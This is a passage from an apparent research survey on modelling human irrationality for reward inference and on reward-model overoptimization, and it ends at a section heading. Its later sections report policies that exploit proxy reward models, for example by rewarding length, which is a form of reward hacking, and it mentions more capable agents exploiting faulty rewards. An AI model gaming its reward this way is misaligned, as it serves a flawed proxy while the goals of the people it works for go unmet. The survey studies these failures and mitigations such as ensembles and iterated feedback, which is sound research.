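Their human model was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each action. In one version, they knew the person's rewards on 7,000 maps and adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's behavior on them. They then held the network fixed and inferred the rewards on 1,000 more maps by adjusting them until the network's output matched the person's behavior. In another version, they knew no rewards, so they trained the network to imitate an optimal person and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.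 This assumes that people are close to optimal. For comparison, they trained the same network on optimal or Boltzmann-rational behavior without adapting it to the person.

The table gives the percentage of the highest possible reward that a system earns by planning for the inferred reward, averaged over each group of people.

| Human model | People without noise | Noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
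| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias did best on average, mostly because neither fixed assumption suited both people whose choices were noisy and people whose choices were not. Assuming optimality recovered only 8.5 percent of the reward when the person was unbiased but noisy. For people without noise, it did about as well as learning, even when they were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and the system can then go there and stay. Some errors that do little harm in this task could therefore matter a lot in others.

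The last row gives results for replacing the network with an exact planning calculation that assumes nearly optimal behavior. For every person without noise, including the biased ones, this exact model recovered more reward than either learned model, because the network's planning errors lost more reward than the wrong assumption about bias did. With noisy people, the exact planner mostly failed. Shah and colleagues expected the network's disadvantage to shrink as networks got better at planning.

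They also measured how well each model predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Human model | Actions predicted correctly | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

A developer who picked the human model with the best held-out predictions would have picked the one that recovered almost none of the reward. The exact planner recovered nearly all of it, yet predicted actions barely better than random guessing, which would be right 20 percent of the time with five actions. Its accuracy was low partly because several actions are often equally good. The model trained from a random start had no assumption tying behavior to good planning, and it ran into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in an actual training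 run, recovering 2.6 percent of the reward for all 12 people.

### The cost of assuming the wrong mistake

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, calculated the exact probability of every candidate reward, which avoided the errors of a neural planner. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time. For example, an optimistic person inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one discounts the future too heavily or looks only a few steps ahead. An observer then watched up to 30 actions in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and inferred the reward using either the correct human model or a Boltzmann model with β = 10.

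An observer with the wrong model of how a person chooses could do worse than if it ignored the person's behavior and kept its prior. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person on a frozen lake can take a detour around a hole to a large reward or go straight to a small one nearby. A person who plans only a few steps ahead does not see the large reward and goes to the small one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann behavior concludes that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one.

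Watching for longer makes this kind of error worse. Suppose the person prefers the distant reward, but the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that they prefer the nearby one. The observer's human model gives each trip to the nearby reward a probability of 10 percent if the person prefers the distant reward and 90 percent if they prefer the nearby one. After three such trips, the probability the observer assigns to the truth has fallen from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

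In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann behavior. An observer that treated a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse, also did better. This supports including several plausible biases among the candidate models, even if no one can measure them precisely. But each simulated person had one bias, chosen by the experimenters, whereas real people have many at once, some of which psychologists have probably not discovered.

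Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that biased people can also reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. In a driving simulation, the driver's concern for speed had four possible values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever the value, so the probability the observer assigned to the true value stayed at about 25 percent. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and that probability typically rose to about 50 percent.

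Noise in a person's choices can help an observer infer how strongly they prefer an option. A rational person choosing between options worth θ and 0 picks the first whenever θ is positive, so their choices don't reveal its size, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person picks it more often as θ grows. But the observer has to know the rationality parameter β to infer the size of θ this way, because a θ of 1 with a β of 1 predicts the same choices as a θ of 2 with a β of 0.5.

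### Fitting only the amount of noise

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They found the β that best explained the simulated people's feedback on four known goals, with five pieces of feedback per goal, and then used it to infer each unknown goal from five more pieces. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot.

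When people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. When people made many mistakes, the fitted β worked much better than the common default of β = 1. Assuming too high a β was much worse than assuming too low a one. Suppose someone picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. With an assumed β of 1, this choice has a probability of 27 percent under the true reward, so the true reward is still a reasonable explanation. With an assumed β of 5, the probability is 0.7 percent, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best explanations at any β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β.

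Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β does no harm assumes unlimited data, so it does not apply here. Ghosal and colleagues inferred each goal from only five pieces of feedback and a prior over 1,000 candidate rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and for extremal bias, a tendency to care about the most intense moment of an experience instead of the total. It did not help with optimism, because the best β for an optimistic person varied a lot between goals, so a value fitted to known goals did not transfer well to new ones. Even for the other two biases, the fitted model often did much worse than the true model of the bias.

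For some strengths of optimism, no reward made the Boltzmann model match the person's behavior. A check of predictive fit would catch this failure, but it would miss the one that occurred under extreme myopia, with a discount factor of 0.1. There the model matched the behavior closely, but it did so about equally well for every reward the researchers sampled, so the fit gave little evidence about which reward the person had.

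In a small study, seven real people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard, but the comparisons were easy and people answered them almost perfectly. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. This choice seems to matter because, in simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated people made few mistakes, and less informative when they made many.

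Seven people are too few to show how large these effects are in general. But developers can easily copy the method wherever they can mix in questions with known answers. How often people get those questions wrong indicates how much to trust the rest of their feedback.

### Using a network to improve a simple model

In most datasets of human choices, researchers did not assign people's goals, so they can compare models only by how well the models predict the choices. One of the largest datasets comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analyzed about 15.2 million of these choices, each between two groups of pedestrians.

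The main simple model had 22 parameters. It assigned a fixed value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. It also had one penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally and another for a group that the car could save only by swerving. The difference between the two groups' totals determined the choice probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison model was a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters.

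The simple model predicted held-out choices better when both models had little training data, and the network did better when they had a lot. On the full dataset, the simple model was 75.6 percent accurate and the network 76.8 percent.

The standard criteria were of little use for choosing between the simple model and the network. AIC per observation was 1.052 for the simple model and 0.999 for the network. With 12 million training choices, the penalty for 3,000 parameters adds only about 0.0005 to this figure, so AIC measures almost nothing but fit. The heavier BIC penalty would add only about 0.004. With so much data, almost any parameter that slightly improves prediction will improve both scores, even if it does little to help anyone understand the choices.

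Agrawal and colleagues instead used the network to find out what the simple model lacked. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the simple model and the network to the same choices.
2. Check that the network predicts held-out choices better. If it does not, there are probably too few data.
3. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Have a person look for what these cases have in common and express it as a new feature.
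5. Add the feature to the simple model, refit it, and repeat until its predictions are about as good as the network's.
6. Test the new features in a fresh experiment.

The third step compares the simple model with the network rather than with the data, because the largest differences from the data are often noise. If 100 people answer a dilemma, the percentage who choose one side has a standard error of up to 5 points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the largest chance error will be around 20 points, so a researcher who starts with the largest differences will spend a lot of time trying to explain noise. The network smooths out much of this noise by learning from similar dilemmas. The comparison works if the network's own errors are smaller than the noise and differ from the simple model's errors.

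The largest gap between prediction and data was in a dilemma between four people and four pets. Of 649 participants, 99.4 percent were recorded as choosing to kill the people, while the simple model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11 and 26 percent. Chance could not produce such a gap with this many participants, so the dilemma was probably shown or recorded incorrectly. A researcher who trusted the data would have tried to fix a model that was roughly right.

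The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In these dilemmas, the car could save a human who was crossing illegally only by swerving into an animal that was crossing legally. In one of them, the simple model predicted that 70 percent of participants would kill the human, and the network predicted 27 percent. The actual figure was 30 percent. The simple model had added the penalty for illegal crossing to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the human's higher value. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favors humans over animals regardless of other factors.

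After four rounds of such changes, the simple model was 76.8 percent accurate, the same as the network, and people could still read every feature and weight. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points in total, but part of that gain came from fixing errors of about 40 points in dilemmas where the original model would have had a car kill a human to spare an animal. Such errors barely change an average over millions of choices.

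Three of the patterns found this way led to preregistered experiments with new participants. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In the second, people excused children who crossed illegally alone, but excused them less when an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. The third pattern, about how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, held in all eight comparisons.

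The procedure also seems promising for reward models, because it turns a large model's advantage into features that an overseer can read and reject. But it can find only what the network has already learned, and someone has to recognize the pattern in the disagreements.

### Short formulas for risky choices

Choices between gambles are another well-studied case. The choices13k dataset contains about 50 people's choices on each of thousands of problems, such as whether to take a sure amount or a chance of a larger one. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) searched for short formulas that predict these choices. Their program combines sums, products, powers and other operations, and keeps a formula only if no simpler one predicts better. They measure complexity by counting the operations, variables and constants in the formula.

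| Formula | Complexity | Fitted constants | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 2 | 0.6457 | 77.2% |
| Expected utility | 14 | 4 | 0.6385 | 81.3% |
| Utility with simple probability weights | 18 | 6 | 0.6355 | 82.0% |
| Prospect theory | 30 | 8 | 0.6338 | 82.4% |
| Prospect theory with an asymmetric comparison | 38 | 10 | 0.6312 | 81.1% |

Cross-entropy is the average log loss per choice on test problems, so lower is better. Accuracy appears to be the share of problems in which the formula picks the more popular gamble.

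Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, says that people do not weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. In the version the program found, the value of a gamble is proportional to

Σ exp(−a(−ln p)^b) × x^c,

where each outcome x has probability p, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.65, to take typical-looking values, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 6.7 percent, and a 99 percent chance gets only 95 percent.

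This formula was 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 82.33 percent for a neural version of prospect theory, which Hong, Fan and Wang quote from a 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues. The difference of 0.07 points would be about six problems even if both models had made predictions for all 8,931 problems that Hong, Fan and Wang used, so the result is best treated as a tie. That is still impressive for a formula with eight constants. Expected utility, with half the complexity, was only about 1 point less accurate.

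AIC and BIC would both have chosen the most complex formula in the table over the prospect-theory formula. It has two more constants and lowers the cross-entropy by 0.0026. Over roughly 450,000 choices, a similar improvement in fit would raise the log-likelihood by about 1,200, while for two extra constants AIC requires a gain of only 2 and BIC a gain of about 13. Yet compared with expected utility, the most complex formula was better at predicting how many people would choose each gamble but slightly worse at predicting which one most people would choose. The best formula therefore depends on what a system will use it for.

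Hong, Fan and Wang also ran an experiment that shows how easily a good model of human choices can stop working. About 2,600 people decided which of two customers to target with a promotion that would raise the customer's chance of buying. Everyone saw each customer's chances before and after the promotion, and half also saw the resulting probabilities of making zero, one or two sales.

In the first group, prospect theory applied to the number of sales correctly predicted the popular option 89 percent of the time. But these people had not seen the probabilities the theory uses and could hardly have calculated them in their heads. This is a real example of the problem Steinhardt and Evans describe, in which a model predicts well using the wrong mechanism.

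A formula based only on the numbers these people saw had an even lower cross-entropy, 0.557 compared with 0.577. When Hong, Fan and Wang applied the formula to the second group, its cross-entropy was 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 from making the same prediction for every problem. Adding a prospect-theory term for the displayed probabilities reduced it to 0.617. Both groups faced the same decisions, and only the display differed. A human model fit to choices made in one interface may therefore fail in another, even if the people and their preferences are the same.

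### When regular behavior looks like noise

A model that cannot represent a regularity in someone's behavior has to treat it as randomness. For example, Ana chooses fruit in the afternoon and cake late at night, and she picks each half the time. A Boltzmann model without a feature for the time of day can at best represent her as indifferent or choosing at random. A model that includes the time could predict every choice.

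In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how much apparent noise is of this kind. They combined data from 1,392 people who had played the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines that pay different average amounts. The first four plays of each game are fixed, and the player then has either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine can help the player choose better later, and people's first free choices are more variable than when they have only one.

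The standard model has three parameters:

P(choose A) = σ((ΔR + αΔI + B)/η).

ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, and ΔI indicates which machine the player knows less about. The parameter α is the bonus for trying the less familiar machine, B is a preference for the left or right side, and η is decision noise. Anything systematic that the other terms leave out ends up in η.

Luo and colleagues compared this simple model with seven neural networks using McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the model's log loss divided by that of a model that makes the same prediction every time. The simple model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385, so a considerable part of what the simple model treated as noise was predictable. A network with only two hidden units scored 0.312, which suggests that much of the missing structure was not very complicated.

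Some of the networks' advantage seems to come from capturing differences between people. Their input identified which participant was playing. When Luo and colleagues withheld that information, the networks predicted choices about as accurately as a simple model with one set of parameters for everyone. The gain from a flexible model may therefore depend as much on the information it receives as on its number of parameters.

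But most of the extra variability in long games remained. The networks that knew the participant were 81.9 percent accurate when the player had one free choice and 75.9 percent accurate when the player had six. That 6-point gap is about the same as the 6.1-point gap for simple models fitted to each person. It was present in people's first game, and taking earlier games into account did not remove it. Predictions also became more accurate as a long game went on and exploring became less useful. Luo and colleagues conclude that people's exploration is substantially random. They acknowledge that boredom, attention or eye movements, which were not recorded, could explain some of the remaining variation.

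A human model therefore needs both more structure than the standard one and a term for real randomness. A model that treats a regularity as noise underestimates β, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be safer than overestimating it. A system that models Ana's choices as random will draw only weak conclusions from them. It will also never learn that the time of day matters, so it cannot ask her about it.

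### What better predictions leave open

A model could predict all of these real choices perfectly without showing what people value. Suppose a lottery ticket offers a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000, so it is worth $10 on average. If people give that chance a weight of 6.7 percent, as in the earlier example, and value money in proportion to its amount, the formula predicts that they will pay up to $67. An assistant that treats the weight as part of what its user wants will buy the ticket for $50, while one that treats it as a mistake will refuse. Both assistants can use the same formula to predict choices, so more choices of this kind cannot show which one is right.

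The same question arises about criminals in the Moral Machine data. Agrawal and colleagues' model became more accurate when they added a rule that denies criminals the protection other humans get, and the pattern appeared again in a new experiment. The pattern may reflect a considered moral view, or a prejudice that participants would disown if someone pointed it out. Asking them would be informative, but deciding how much their answers should count against their choices requires a normative assumption.

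## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers also run experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people, because records of real choices do not reveal what people want. The large model's scores are defined as the true reward, so researchers can measure how much a smaller reward model's mistakes reduce the amount of that reward a policy achieves.

### The gold-reward design

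The design has four steps:

1. A large, fixed "gold" reward model scores pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
2. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on these comparisons, as developers would on people's comparisons.
3. They optimize a policy against the proxy.
4. They score the policy's answers with the gold model, which played no direct part in the optimization.

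Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs and held out 10,000 of these.

They optimized against the proxy reward in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, in which they adjusted the policy itself with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for language models.

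One test question used by Gao and colleagues was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy model with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked of 100 answers was about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34, below the policy's overall average of zero. Results on single questions are erratic, so they averaged over many.

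### How the gold reward rises and falls

Averaged this way, the gold reward first rises and then falls as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 answers give a d of about 2.4. The curves that fitted best were

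best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in gold reward. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means that overoptimization sets in sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. The table shows this for invented coefficients, with α = 1.

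| Answers sampled | 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, β = 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Gold reward, β = 0.125 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.91 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

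The two coefficients seem to reflect different kinds of error. Suppose first that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Searching for high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the gold score rises by only

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

for each point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But noise of this kind can never make the gold reward fall. For that, the proxy has to fail on answers unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such failures.

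The formula for the reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred in place of a gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

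### The size of the proxy and the amount of data

With 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and the whole benefit came from a lower β. AIC and BIC, which penalize every parameter, would have ranked these proxies in the opposite order.

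More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted little better than chance. Past the threshold, all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this.

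Training on new comparisons lowered the held-out loss more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, however, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites other experiments in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward and earned less true reward.

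Penalizing divergence from the initial policy, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and later experiments with ensembles found a small penalty useful.

### How much optimization the data can support

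Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a very simple model. Every possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy learns about the rewards only from M comparisons, and its divergence from a policy that knows nothing about them is at most K. Its average gain is then at most

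σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, K, applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best answers. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve this limit up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

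Suppose p is 1 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, the second limit is 3.3σ, and a divergence above 5.3 cannot raise it. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at about 550 answers. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5σ, and sampling up to about 54,000 answers could still help. A developer with 100 times as much data can therefore search about 100 times as many answers, but the maximum gain rises by only 37 percent.

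Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of answers searched.

The highest gold reward grew very slowly with the amount of data, M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, and the data do not show which of the two is better. With noisy labels, a third of which were wrong, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favored √(ln M). The diminishing returns are well established, but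 the exact formula is less certain.

The result is also of limited use for deciding when to stop, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer cannot do, and no one knows p for a real system. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

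### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

If overoptimization comes mostly from answers unlike those in the data, labeling the new policy's answers and retraining the proxy on them should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' curve implies that dividing the total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward. The second round therefore adds 0.69βd, and the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

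Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it.

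Without the extra rounds, the gold reward eventually collapsed below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. Part of the benefit must therefore come from which answers are compared, not just from having more data, which fits the coverage bound that Dandapanthula and colleagues proved. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method the researchers tried.

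They also compared ways of combining the proxies from different rounds:

| Reward used in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Newest proxy only | large improvement over a single round |
| Average of all proxies' scores | no clear advantage over the newest one |
| One proxy with the average of all proxies' weights | about the same, and cheaper to run |
| Lowest score from any proxy | much better with 160 million parameters than with 70 million |

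The 160-million-parameter proxies outperformed the smaller ones throughout. Averaging scores and taking the lowest score improved the most with size, and by the fourth round both methods did almost as well as pooling all the data.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because a better proxy usually could not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that the policy continues from round to round and that rounds are short, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round. Developers who want to keep a policy between rounds therefore need to end each round before the policy overoptimizes, but they cannot see the gold reward, which would show when to stop.

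### Equally accurate proxies, different policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this works. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each time flipping a different share of the training labels. They then used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

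For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy and the policy's success. Success is the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict success, but proxies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

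These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect, because Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in how many of their labels were wrong, a difference that accuracy detects well. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

The way of measuring accuracy also mattered. Three changes had noticeable effects:

- **Testing on the right prompts.** With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on math questions had a correlation of 0.61 with success on math questions, while accuracy on chat questions had one of only 0.29. With PPO this pattern disappeared, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.
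- **Testing on answers of the right quality.** For best-of-n sampling, the most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good answer against a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further, so mistakes about the best answers matter more. Which language model had written the answers made no consistent difference.
- **Testing several answers to each prompt.** A system picks among answers to the same prompt, and a test with five answers checks more of that ordering than a test with two.

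The table gives the rank correlations with success for the last of these changes. The ξ coefficient measures how closely one ranking determines another, and calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from how often it is right.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ξ coefficient, five answers per prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 |
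| Calibration error, five answers per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Extra answers help only slightly, and ranking five answers takes more work than comparing two. When Wen and colleagues kept the number of comparisons the same, extra answers still helped somewhat with best-of-n sampling but gave no significant advantage with PPO.

Accuracy, however it is defined, does not show what kind of mistakes a proxy makes. If the only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much of the proxy's apparent gain is real: 21 percent at 65 percent accuracy, 50 percent at 75 percent accuracy and 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy. The gold reward would never fall. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. Some of those proxies must have had errors that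 a search could exploit. Equally accurate models can also train policies differently because their rewards differ in variance, which Razin and colleagues studied.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust, whether that loss comes from model size or the amount of training data. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues used one gold model and mostly averaged over several training runs, which hides the differences between the individual proxies a developer has to choose among.

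### Scoring with several proxies

A developer can also train several proxies and combine their scores instead of picking one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for k proxies with scores R₁ to R_k:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalized: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

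Suppose three proxies score three answers, and only the first answer is good. One proxy greatly overrates the second answer, and all three overrate the third. Here λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bad, one proxy fooled | 1.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bad, all proxies fooled | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

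The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, but the two cautious rules do not. All three rules rank the third answer first.

The worst-case rule also needs a precaution because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward. One proxy might score every answer to a prompt lower than the others do, and the ensemble would then follow that proxy alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

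Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five proxies, a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

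With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold reward by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on divergence, with a weight of 0.01, removed the rest without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the gold reward. Ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit adds to that of using larger proxies.

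Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using comparisons and labels from people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The accuracy of these 25 on held-out data usually varied by no more than a percentage point. Yet on two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. They disagreed even more on answers from a policy optimized against one of them, and the problem persisted at larger sizes.

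Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles of the kind Coste and colleagues used, and that both worked better than single models. But overoptimization remained where all the members made the same mistake. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. The worst-case rule did worse than the mean, the median or a penalty on disagreement.

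The source of the labels probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. If human raters tend to prefer longer summaries, every proxy will learn that preference, and no combination of the proxies' scores can reveal the mistake. When a gold model provides the labels, whatever it consistently scores highly counts as good, so Coste and colleagues' experiments could not have detected this kind of error.

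### Whether a larger reward model is safer

In these experiments, larger reward models were safer once they had enough data to learn anything. Gao and colleagues' models needed about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, size made almost no difference. With 90,000, larger models were safer across the whole range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues saw the same advantage with 46,000 comparisons, a quarter of them mislabeled. Wolf and colleagues got useful proxies from 1,000 comparisons per round, and the larger ones were better, so the threshold probably varies with the task and the pretrained model.

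None of these studies found an amount of data at which a larger proxy was clearly worse. Underfitting therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than overfitting, even when the proxy had far more parameters than training comparisons. Canale reports a similar result for methods without a separate reward model, where a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

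Stopping training after a fixed number of steps can exaggerate the advantage of large proxies. Coste and colleagues found that policies improved more slowly against large proxies, so those policies had less opportunity to exploit the proxy in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing proxies at equal divergence.

A more serious limitation is that the gold model was larger than every proxy in the experiments that varied the proxy's size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it also had the same architecture as the proxies, and they acknowledge that correlations between reward models could make the results misleading. A bigger proxy may have done better partly because it was more like the gold model, and it might not become more like a person in the same way. The experiments also did not test reward models that are more capable than the people whose judgments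 they learn from, which is the case that matters most for overseeing advanced systems.

### What a neural gold reward cannot show about people

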